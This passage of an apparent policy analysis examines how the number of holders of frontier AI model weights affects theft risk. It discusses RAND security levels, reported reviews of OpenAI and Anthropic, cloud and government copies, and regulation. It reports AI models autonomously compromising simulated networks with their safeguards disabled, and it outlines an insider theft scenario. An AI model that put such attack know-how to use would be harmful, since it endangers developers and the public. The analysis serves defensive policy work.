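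Forethought's answer depends on who is trying to steal the weights. If a merger of projects made the weights harder to steal, weaker groups might no longer be able to steal them. China has more skill and money than most attackers, and a merger might give it a stronger reason to try. Forethought therefore thinks merging is more likely to limit the spread of dangerous models than to keep them from China. For the most capable state attackers, the number of projects may matter less than the weakest-link claim suggests.

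Readers challenged this part of the paper online. One argued that several projects would be far less secure than a single one, because together they would be only as secure as the weakest. The reader added that more projects would mean more people who could talk or spy.

One of the researchers replied that several projects need not be as secure as a single project would be, as long as each is secure enough for the risk. They expected that the US government could bring two to five projects up to SL4, the level meant to stop most standard state operations, and perhaps to SL5. This fairly answers the claim that only the comparison with one project matters, but the security each project needs rises with the number of projects. If a 5 percent yearly risk of theft is acceptable for one project, five projects with independent risks must each get down to about 1 percent to keep the combined risk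 at 5 percent. RAND also judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible for anyone.

A different reader argued that a merger should shrink the attack surface if total resources stayed the same, since one security team could check one set of code libraries instead of three slightly different sets. The researcher answered with a toy example in which the government merges three labs of 100 employees each to beat China, and adds so many resources that the merged project has 1,000 employees. Without the merger, there would have been only 300 people to protect.

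The reader's comparison held total resources fixed, while the researcher's assumed that merging would more than triple them. If everyone could copy the weights and a state had the same 0.1 percent chance of recruiting each person, the yearly risk from recruitment would be 63 percent for the merged project and 26 percent for the three labs. But a project with 1,000 employees could let only 50 of them copy the weights, so the example shows only that a merged project could be more exposed.

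Neither comparison fits how the number of holders has grown. New developers and new cloud or government copies have mostly come with their own staff, machines and buildings, so the number of holders and their total size have increased together. Forethought is right that these are separate causes of risk, but both are now adding to it.

Another reader illustrated the problem with invented numbers. A hacker has a 50 percent chance of success against a single project, or a 33 percent chance against each of three smaller projects because the hacker must divide its effort. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft from the three is 70 percent. If the risks are nested, so that an attack that works on one project works on all of them, the chance is only 33 percent, and three projects are safer than one. The result therefore depends on the share of attacks that exploit mistakes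 specific to one project.

The discussion also covered whether a merger would make the weights more tempting to steal. One reader objected that a model of a given ability is equally worth stealing whoever owns it. The researcher admitted some confusion on this point but maintained that a national project would signal to China that the US considered the technology decisive. The paper now uses "motivation" instead of "incentive".

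By the end, the researcher tentatively agreed that a single project would probably be more secure than several. They did not settle whether several projects could be secure enough, and nobody offered evidence about how many the government could protect.

### Why know-how is harder to confine than a file

Know-how is the clearest example of an asset that becomes more exposed as more people and more firms have it. In a July 2026 study for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the 2024 method to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They consulted 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Most also apply to weights, but six are specific to know-how, including drawing secrets out of employees in conversation and learning them from former employees.

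A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but a valuable idea may take only a few sentences to explain. Workshop participants said that a breakthrough as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Engineers need to know a technique to use it, so it ends up in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Outsiders can sometimes work out part of it from how a product behaves.

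Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore center their five insight security levels on compartmentalization, which limits each person to the secrets they need. At level 2, this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments, and level 4 separates them with encryption. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and researchers face travel restrictions and may live on site. The experts broadly agreed that the highest levels would greatly reduce productivity, but disagreed about whether the added security was worth it.

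An organization can compartmentalize a secret only among its own staff. If three rivals have discovered the same technique, a spy can approach whichever is most careless. Employees who change jobs take their knowledge with them, and the experts thought even amateurs could exploit former employees. The weakest-link claim therefore fits know-how better than it fits weights, at least when several firms have the same secret.

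With more firms, someone is also likely to rediscover or publish a technique sooner, which makes stealing it less worthwhile. Until then, a stolen technique can still save a lot of computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a state two years behind on methods would need eight times as much computing power as the leader for the same result.

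A new developer has both weights and research secrets that a state could steal. A cloud company or government laboratory that only runs a copy of another developer's model holds few of that developer's research secrets.

According to the 2026 study, holders at the highest security levels would need isolated facilities and staff with security clearances or an equivalent, which could take years to arrange and might require government help. If the government can build or approve only a few such facilities a year, each additional project would have to wait longer or accept weaker security.

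### Attacks run by AI models

RAND classifies attackers on the assumption that skill costs money. AI models that can hack without human help make that assumption less reliable. RAND warned in 2024 that its scores reflected what was feasible at the time and could change substantially.

The strongest evidence of such a change comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

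Eight months later, two OpenAI models compromised a much harder network, Zero Energy, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute built the network with stronger security controls and did not deliberately plant a way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per run, so the $1,000 budget that RAND gives an amateur attacker would cover five runs at that price.

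The conditions favored the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also turned off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is good evidence that it can reliably hack this network but doesn't show how often it would succeed against others.

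The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by saying that organizations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even at 100 times that cost, a real attack would be within the budget of a single professional hacker.

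An attacker would first need a comparable model without safeguards, and one source is models whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute found that these models trailed the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. If the gap stays the same, hackers could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027. The institute cautioned that the July result did not predict how soon downloadable models would match the recent jumps in ability.

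A state that steals a strong hacking model from a poorly protected holder can use it to attack the others. The holders' risks are then no longer independent, and a newcomer with weak security endangers existing holders even when it shares no suppliers, staff or software with them.

### Whether cheaper attacks hurt weak holders most

By making attacks easier, AI probably raises the risk to weak and strong holders by different amounts, depending on the attacker. A leading cyber power may already be able to steal from a weak holder, so AI can't raise that risk much further, but it could make stealing from a strong holder much easier. A smaller state may have had little chance of stealing from anyone, and it will become able to steal from weak holders first. The figures below are invented and assume one weak holder, one strong holder and independent risks.

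| Attacker | Risk to weak holder | Risk to strong holder | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading cyber power, before AI | 95% | 10% | 95.5% |
| Leading cyber power, with AI | 98% | 40% | 98.8% |
| Smaller state, before AI | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Smaller state, with AI | 50% | 5% | 52.5% |

In this example, the leading power's chance of stealing at least one model barely changes, but the strong holder's risk quadruples, which is serious if that holder has the better model. Nearly all of the increase in the smaller state's chance comes from the weak holder. A poorly protected newcomer therefore adds most to the danger by exposing a model to attackers who previously could not steal one.

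Some test results suggest that as AI models improve, they become able to attack easier targets first. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports how often models could attack real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of easy challenges, up from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 15 to 30 percent on medium challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. The gain was largest on easy challenges, but it was larger on hard challenges than on medium ones.

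But good defenses may not stay ahead for long. In less than a year, models tested on the institute's networks went from beating a weak network in some attempts to beating a hardened one every time. A holder that relies on being harder to hack than its rivals may keep that advantage only for the months until the next model appears.

If AI does much of the hacking, a state with few skilled people can try all the holders at once and use its best people on the most valuable ones. The tests covered only digital attacks, though. Recruiting an employee or getting into a guarded building still takes people and time, so these routes may become relatively more important at holders with excellent digital security.

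Monitoring is the largest gap in this evidence. The AI Security Institute noted in July that its simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalize a model for setting off alerts. Strong and weak holders probably differ a great deal in these respects, and an attack that takes five hours gives an attentive team time to stop it. If a newcomer buys well-configured systems but has nobody watching them overnight, its network would be in much the same position as the one that GPT-6.2 Astra beat 12 times out of 12.

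## Security assessments of how well each developer is protected

A poorly protected newcomer adds most to the risk of theft when the existing developers are well protected. Outsiders know little about those developers' defenses, partly because a company that described them fully would help thieves. The public evidence consists of a newspaper's report on security reviews of two companies, the companies' own statements, and researchers' scores for written safety policies.

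### The reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times described security reviews that found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). A company at SL3 can probably keep out a crime syndicate, but not a standard operation by a leading cyber power.

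Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council staffer who has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully reaches SL3 and that stopping a state like China takes much more than that. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on cybersecurity didn't match their warnings about AI, and thought the government should require them to do more. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) adds that stronger security could be very costly for the companies.

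It is less clear who carried out the reviews. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) mentions RAND only as the author of the scale. Anthropic is the source of the claim that RAND also did the reviews, and it objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the Financial Times report.

A reviewer without internal access can study published policies and talk to people who have worked at a company, but cannot check whether staff follow the rules. An outside rating can therefore be too low if the company has strong controls it has never disclosed, or too high if its engineers routinely bypass the controls it has disclosed. Such a review cannot easily support a rating as precise as "at or just below SL3".

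Other recent news doesn't settle how well developers are protected. Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, but a thief who gets into a company's systems may still need several more steps to reach its weights. OpenAI has also hired from the CIA to counter foreign spies, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. These recruits know how intelligence services work, but they will need time to change how a company runs.

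### What Anthropic puts out of scope

Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. The name resembles RAND's SL3, but Anthropic defined its standard separately. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that ASL-3 should protect weights against most attackers, and it lists those it does not cover:

- state programs that specifically target the company, for example with new attack methods or recruited insiders
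- roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks from flaws nobody else knows about
- insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access

Anthropic kept the main exclusions in its next risk report, published in August 2026. Sophisticated insiders and states with novel attacks remain out of scope, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also said that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop such attackers.

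These admissions make the dispute over RAND's access less important. RAND's definition of SL3 covers insiders with significant access, and Anthropic excludes many of those insiders from ASL-3. A company that only meets ASL-3 would therefore fall somewhat short of SL3, as Rosen said. Anthropic may do better in practice than it promises, since its controls also hinder attackers it calls out of scope. But nothing it has published suggests it is close to SL4. OpenAI's rating has less support because it depends on two unnamed people and Rosen.

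Before May 2025, Anthropic's insider exclusion was narrower, explicitly covering only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company then changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Critics have since asked whether this also covers people at the cloud companies that run its models. Though made in a footnote, the change is important because using an insider is one of the main ways for a state to get past good digital security.

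### How the controls slow a thief

Anthropic's February and August reports each list ten security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over an unrestricted connection of ten gigabits per second. If the company capped outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second, copying them would take 23 days, which gives a security team far more time to notice. Answers to customers are mostly text and take up little space, so a cap need not interfere much with selling access to the model.

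Another control requires a second employee to approve access to the weights. In an earlier example, a state had a 0.1 percent yearly chance of recruiting any given employee, which gave it a 5 percent chance of recruiting at least one of 50. Its chance of recruiting two or more is only about 0.12 percent, if the recruitments are independent. But the control depends on the second employee checking the request. If approvers accept half of all bad requests without checking, the state's chance of getting access is about 2.5 percent, half of what it would be without the rule.

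A thief who tricks an employee into giving up a password would still need the employee's physical security key to log in, and sensitive systems would reject commands from unapproved network locations. Users of privileged accounts also have to log in again every hour. Anthropic lets only approved software run on employees' devices and blocks attempts to write weights to storage outside its own secure systems. In 2024 it planned to set out decoys, including fake model weights, that would reveal an intruder who accessed them.

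Outsiders cannot tell how well these controls work, because in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* the company redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Redacting them is sensible, since a list of exceptions would help a thief.

Each control also protects only the copies it covers. A cap on outgoing data at one site does not protect a copy of the same file at another site without a cap. In August, Anthropic, which knows where its own copies are, said that protecting weights was becoming harder partly because new computing power was coming online at providers with uneven security. This is the weakest-link claim applied to extra copies.

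Anthropic gave two other reasons. The first is that models are improving faster than defenses, which makes attackers more capable. The second is that the company's tighter checks on customers and better defenses against distillation make it harder to get at its models by other means, so theft becomes more attractive by comparison. If the same is true elsewhere, a developer that blocks distillation without improving its weight security may lead a state to steal the model instead of copying its answers. Anthropic has some interest in presenting the problem as hard for everyone, but all three reasons are plausible.

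The August report also disclosed the existence of a model that Anthropic called Model 2. The commentator thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that its theft would be extremely bad and objected that Anthropic still had only ASL-3 protections. A developer's most valuable weights may belong to a model that customers have never used, so security has to be in place before the model is ready.

### Scores for the other developers

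The newspaper's report covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. For most other developers, the main public evidence is the promises in their frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The twelve companies include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, but no Chinese developer.

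Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. Protection against theft falls under risk treatment, where the median was 21 percent and a company combining the best existing practices would also have scored 54 percent.

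These scores are a poor guide to which company's weights are easiest to steal. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good or whether the company kept it. A company could have excellent security and a vague framework, or the reverse. The frameworks also cover matters other than security, such as testing models and deciding who can halt a release. Anthropic had the best score of the twelve, but its security was at or just below SL3 a year later.

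The frameworks show how firmly companies have committed themselves. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, and that some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, usually because it relied on words like "severe" instead of measurable terms. The frameworks are therefore little help in estimating the yearly risk of theft used in the probability formula.

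Several companies also judged their own risk relative to competitors. Stelling and colleagues warned that this could let standards slip across the industry. In Varian's weakest-link model, careful firms similarly cut back to match the least careful one.

The companies' stated aims for weight security also differ. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework tie RAND's security levels to what a model can do. They recommend SL2 for several dangerous abilities and SL4 for models that could automate AI research, but say that Google's adoption of such measures may depend on whether others adopt them too. xAI's 2025 framework aimed to stop a motivated thief without state backing. Meta's promised to prevent theft of the most dangerous models as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Only Google's framework had a stated aim of stopping standard state operations,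 and only for the models for which it recommended SL4.

Several leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so nobody needs to steal those weights. Outsiders have even less evidence about how well these developers protect the models they keep private.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of how well AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments. They did best on methods for tracing AI-made content, such as watermarks, and worst on securing model weights. Part of this gap may reflect what companies disclosed, since they like to publicize watermarks and have good reasons to keep security details quiet.

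In August 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, published a leaderboard comparing how much it cost to break the safeguards that stop models from helping with harmful requests. The cost varied more than a hundredfold between companies, so someone with a harmful purpose can choose the model that is cheapest to misuse. The leaderboard did not measure weight security, but a spy can similarly look for the company that is easiest to steal from. The spy's search is harder, because anyone with an account can test a model's safeguards, whereas testing a company's defenses against theft risks detection.

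| Assessment | Date | Result | What it rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews described by the Financial Times | December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 | Practice: weight security, apparently from outside |
| Stelling and colleagues | December 2025 | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8%, median of twelve companies 18% | Written promises: all catastrophic risks |
| Study cited in *International AI Safety Report 2025* | November 2025 | Lowest commitment to weight security | Practice: keeping voluntary promises |
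| FAR.AI leaderboard | August 2026 | More than a hundredfold difference in cost | Practice: safeguards against misuse, not weight security |

### What a new holder adds when nobody can stop a leading state

If OpenAI and Anthropic are typical of the best-protected developers, a leading state can probably already steal weights from at least one holder. Adding another holder then has little effect on whether that state succeeds, but it can greatly increase the chances of success for attackers that SL3 defenses usually stop, such as a smaller state or a crime syndicate.

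In the example below, six existing holders are near SL3 and a newcomer is near SL2. The last row shows what happens if the six improve to SL4 and the newcomer does not. The yearly risks are invented, and the calculation assumes they are independent.

| Attacker | Risk to each of the six | Chance of a theft from the six | Newcomer's risk | Chance of a theft from the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | 50% | 98.4% | 80% | 99.7% |
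| Smaller state or crime syndicate | 3% | 16.7% | 40% | 50.0% |
| Leading state, with the six at SL4 | 5% | 26.5% | 80% | 85.3% |

The newcomer adds about one percentage point to the leading state's chance of success but triples the weaker attackers' chance. If the original six reach SL4, the newcomer adds 59 points to the leading state's chance. A government that helps a few developers reach SL4 and ignores the rest could therefore waste much of its effort.

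The first row depends on the 50 percent figure, which an SL3 rating does not establish. A defense that fails to stop most standard state operations may still stop some. If the leading state's yearly chance of stealing from each of the six were only 10 percent, its chance of at least one theft would be 47 percent without the newcomer and 89 percent with it, so the newcomer would add a lot of risk even from the strongest attacker.

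The higher figure becomes more plausible if a state can keep trying. An attack with a 13 percent chance of success has about a 50 percent chance of working at least once in five independent attempts, and RAND estimates that a top cyber power could make far more than five a year. Failed attempts may alert the target, though, which would make later ones less likely to work.

Even when a leading state could steal weights from any developer, a poorly protected newcomer saves it effort and may let it get them months earlier. The state can use common methods against the newcomer and keep its undisclosed vulnerabilities and best-placed agents for other operations. When the yearly probability of theft is already close to 100 percent, adding an easy target matters less, but it still has these two effects, which the probability doesn't reflect.

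### Why developers do not promise SL4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

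Anthropic's plans are more modest. For the weapons models, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and for the research models, ambitious projects to explore how to stop the world's best-resourced attackers. It had launched the first of these projects by April 2026, but that does not mean the defenses are in place.

Anthropic explains the difference as a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safety while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic cannot commit on its own to the industry-wide recommendations, but it has promised to follow them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

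This argument is stronger for pausing development than for protecting weights, because a developer that pauses gives up its lead but one that guards its weights may keep it. Still, strong security costs money, slows research, and is worth less to a developer if its rivals' weights are easy to steal. Google's position on industry-wide adoption suggests that it shares Anthropic's view. If enough companies have made similar conditional promises, a firm commitment by a few could lead the rest to follow, as in Heal and Kunreuther's models.

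Anthropic's policy says that a developer's defenses should match the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Under this standard, members of such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights, so a reliable international agreement could lower the level of security they need. However, the agreement would have to bind intelligence services that work in secret.

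### Rules that set a minimum

A minimum standard for every holder would address the problem more directly than voluntary promises. Varian proposed something similar for weakest-link cases, a required standard of care with liability for anyone who falls short. Existing rules include parts of this, but they mostly let each company choose its own standard.

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity from providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's code of practice and giving the EU AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. The code, published in July 2025, requires signatories to name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing, and to adopt security measures that meet that goal. An earlier draft set RAND's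 SL3 as a minimum, but the final version sets no RAND level.

Companies have considerable freedom in how they meet the code. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, published a sample framework based mainly on the code, with some example wording and some blanks for developers to fill in. Two signatories could fill them in differently and end up with very different defenses.

The code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. This is reasonable, because a thief would gain little from the weaker model. Its other gaps matter more. The code does not bind companies that have not signed it, and Meta declined to sign in 2025, though the Act still applies to models that Meta offers in Europe. Neither the code nor the Act covers a developer that stays out of the European market, or a government that runs a model solely for military or national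 security purposes. A cloud company that only hosts another firm's model does not become its provider.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers. The law doesn't specify how strong that security must be or which attackers it should stop.

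According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A single fine would be small next to the cost of training a frontier model. Tying fines to a company's own promises also gives it a reason to promise less. For example, a company that promises SL4 but reaches only SL3 has broken its promise, while one that promises "appropriate" security and reaches SL2 may not have.

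SB 53's framework requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A start-up with a frontier-class model but little revenue can therefore be exempt, and such start-ups are among the newcomers most likely to have weak security. The requirement also does not cover cloud companies or government laboratories that only run somebody else's model.

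The White House accord, voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026, has closer deadlines. According to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Neither deadline sets a required level of weight security, but if the standards cover weight security, the accord could become the first of the three to give these companies a common minimum.

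Outside auditors could also fill a gap, since Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors in risk management. An auditor with access could check whether engineers bypass the approval rule or whether old copies of the weights are stored outside the protected systems. Anthropic says RAND could not see either of these. But auditors need a standard to audit against, and the deadline for hiring them is a month before the deadline for the standards.

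The six companies include SpaceX, the parent of xAI, and Google, which both develops models and runs a cloud business. They do not include Amazon or Microsoft, whose clouds run other developers' models, or any foreign developer or government holder such as Los Alamos. Even if the accord raises the security of most leading American developers, a state could still steal the same weights from a holder that never signed.

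## Copies held by cloud companies and governments

Many closed models run on machines owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft or a government, as well as on their developer's own. The weakest-link claim is strongest for these outside copies, because they don't add a new competitor whose presence would make a theft matter less.

### Where the copies run

Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that customers could use Claude Opus 4.6 directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. Anthropic had no more capable model at the time, even for internal use.

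Amazon also runs Claude Gov, a version with extra training for national security work, on its Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users need at least a Secret clearance and must work from accredited networks. In February, Anthropic did not monitor how they used the model. The most capable Claude Gov model was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is weaker than Opus 4.6, so a thief would have preferred one of the commercial copies.

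The best-documented government copy is at Los Alamos. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to put o1 or a similar model on the Venado supercomputer, and it eventually installed o3. Researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) share the machine. According to the article by Keating that van der Weij quotes, the weights arrived in May 2025 and Venado moved to a secure network in August. If those dates are right, the laboratory had the weights for about three months before Venado moved to that network. Los Alamos says only that the move took place earlier in the year.

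Less is public about other copies. OpenAI's commercial models run on Microsoft's Azure, and OpenAI has announced large contracts for computing power with Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon, but it is not clear from these contracts which buildings store the weights. In 2025 Google began offering Gemini on hardware in customers' own buildings, including systems with no internet connection. These customers physically possess the machines, even if Google designed the software to keep them from reading the weights.

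| Model | Whose machines | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial Claude models | Cloud companies, including Amazon and Google | Paying customers |
| Claude Gov | Amazon, in its Secret and Top Secret clouds | Cleared users on accredited networks |
| OpenAI's o3 on Venado | Los Alamos | Researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories |
| OpenAI's commercial models | Microsoft and other suppliers of computing power | Paying customers |
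| Gemini on disconnected systems | The customer, or a contractor | The customer's staff |

The last two columns differ because people can use a model without holding its weights. A Sandia researcher, for example, can send questions to o3 while the weights stay at Los Alamos. Contractors who got hold of an Anthropic access key in April 2026 could likewise use a restricted model without having its weights. A cloud company can also sell access to a model that runs on somebody else's machines, so a product listing does not prove that the company holds the weights.

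Limits on who may use a model do not restrict someone who steals its weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but has extra filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only by invitation, but any company that stores Fable 5 to serve it also has the weights of Mythos 5.

Developers and cloud companies do not publish how many copies of the weights exist, which buildings hold them, or how many people could access them. This secrecy is sensible, but it leaves outsiders without most of what they would need to estimate how much risk the copies add.

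### The dispute over cloud executives

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia to offer Claude through Microsoft. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, responded in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that a developer's weights can be no safer than the data centers that run them. "RSP" stands for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

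The argument began with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was then in force. The policy listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers that ASL-3 security should stop, and it made no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude. Claude was available in many Amazon and Google cloud regions, so Habryka inferred that its weights were in many ordinary data centers. Any one of those regions probably held the weights but may not have, because a cloud company can send a request from one region to another.

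Habryka then described a possible theft in which a senior executive at a cloud company orders its espionage team to take the weights. The team changes the entry logs, or redirects the network traffic that sets up a new server, so that a machine with the weights ends up where nobody is watching. Anthropic probably has no cameras in the building, and the owner could probably alter any logs Anthropic has. A machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a skilled team with unlimited physical access could probably read them from its memory.

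Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections cover all of the company's deployment environments, including cloud environments, but could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, said instead that the threat was out of scope because the May 2025 update had excluded sophisticated insiders. Habryka reported that Clinton later pointed to the same update.

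The two replies are compatible, because Anthropic can apply the same standard everywhere while that standard leaves out certain attackers. But the second reply makes the first less reassuring, since a cloud copy can have full ASL-3 protection and still be exposed to the people who run the data center.

Karnofsky also doubted that cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft. Habryka thought it about 50 percent likely that one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about 6 percent likely that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. If only a company with a capable team would try, the chance of an attempt is 12 percent when such a team exists. These figures rest on Habryka's guesses, and an attempt could fail.

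Habryka imagined that 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, and that stealing Claude would raise the company's chance of having the best model by 10 percentage points. The theft would then be worth about 3 percent of the company's value. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, it would pay only if getting caught cost Microsoft less than 30 percent of its value. A critic objected that executives facing prison do not make this sort of calculation. Habryka replied that Volkswagen's executives had cheated on emissions tests for a smaller gain.

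Karnofsky's doubts about theft by a cloud company are reasonable, but they have little bearing on theft by a state. A foreign intelligence service could recruit or threaten someone who manages a data center without the company's executives knowing. That person would find it harder to avoid cameras and colleagues without an executive's help. But the weights would be in the same memory, and the risk to the cloud company's share price would not deter the state.

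### How many people are insiders

Version 2.2 classed insiders as sophisticated if they had, or could request, access to "systems that process model weights". Habryka and the people he consulted had assumed that "insiders" meant Anthropic's staff, which would make the excluded group about 50 to 100 people. If the term also covered people at the cloud companies, Habryka estimated the group at 2,000 to 3,000.

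If a state has a 0.1 percent chance each year of recruiting any particular person, as in the earlier example, its yearly chance of recruiting at least one is 5 to 10 percent for the smaller group and 86 to 95 percent for the larger one.

Karnofsky disagreed with this calculation's assumption that everyone in the group could copy the weights. He did not think that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to weights, and he guessed that someone who could only log in to the same machines would struggle to copy them. If only one in 50 of the larger group could succeed, the state's chance of recruiting someone who could copy the weights falls to between 4 and 6 percent, so the number of people with access to the machines matters much less than what that access lets them do.

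Karnofsky added that he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access, and did not know why the policy was worded more broadly. On that reading, ASL-3 should stop a data center technician without authorized access, because the exception for sophisticated insiders would not apply. Karnofsky's impression was that it would stop the technician, although he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls. Habryka still thought that many people at the cloud companies could take the weights, but he lowered his estimate of how many had both motive and opportunity, to hundreds or perhaps only tens.

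### What later versions of the policy say

Karnofsky said he would argue for a clearer passage in the next version. Habryka had suggested an explicit exception for major cloud providers, a different word for "insider", or at least a definition of it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, includes none of these changes. It no longer lists the attackers that ASL-3 should stop, so the sentence that started the dispute is gone.

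The February 2026 risk report still does not say whether an Amazon technician is an insider. It repeats the old definition of sophisticated insiders and the claim that ASL-3 should protect against corporate espionage.

Version 3.4 offers some evidence for each reading. Its notes on the May 2025 change justify excluding sophisticated insiders partly because only a "relatively small number of employees" might be able to steal a model, which fits Habryka's reading better. But its recommendations for the whole industry mention malicious employees "and other insiders", so Anthropic sometimes uses "insider" for people it does not employ.

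According to the same notes, Anthropic thought the exclusion acceptable because, at that level of ability, its main worry was that large numbers of people would get unrestricted use of a model that could help them make weapons. It thought this more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than through theft. Karnofsky likewise said he was mainly concerned about individuals and small groups of terrorists. This reasoning is a reasonable basis for setting priorities against terrorists, but it does not address theft by a state that wants the weights for its own hackers or AI industry.

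Habryka has the stronger argument about the wording. The more important question is whether a cloud employee could extract Claude's weights, which depends on controls that neither Anthropic nor its partners have described publicly.

### When the partner is better protected

Copies held outside the developer can be well protected. Large cloud companies have defended themselves against state hackers for many years, employ far more security staff than most developers, and design some of their own chips and servers. A classified facility has guards, cleared staff and a network cut off from the internet. An attacker who could trick a developer's engineer into running a malicious program might have no comparable way into Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

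Even a well-protected copy adds a route for theft as long as the original remains. Suppose a developer has a 10 percent yearly risk of theft and a classified facility has a 2 percent risk. If the risks are independent, giving the facility a copy raises the chance of a theft to 11.8 percent. If anyone who could steal from the facility could also steal from the developer, the chance stays at 10 percent. The chance would fall to 2 percent only if the developer moved its sole copy to the facility, which is impractical for a company that has to serve customers and train the next model.

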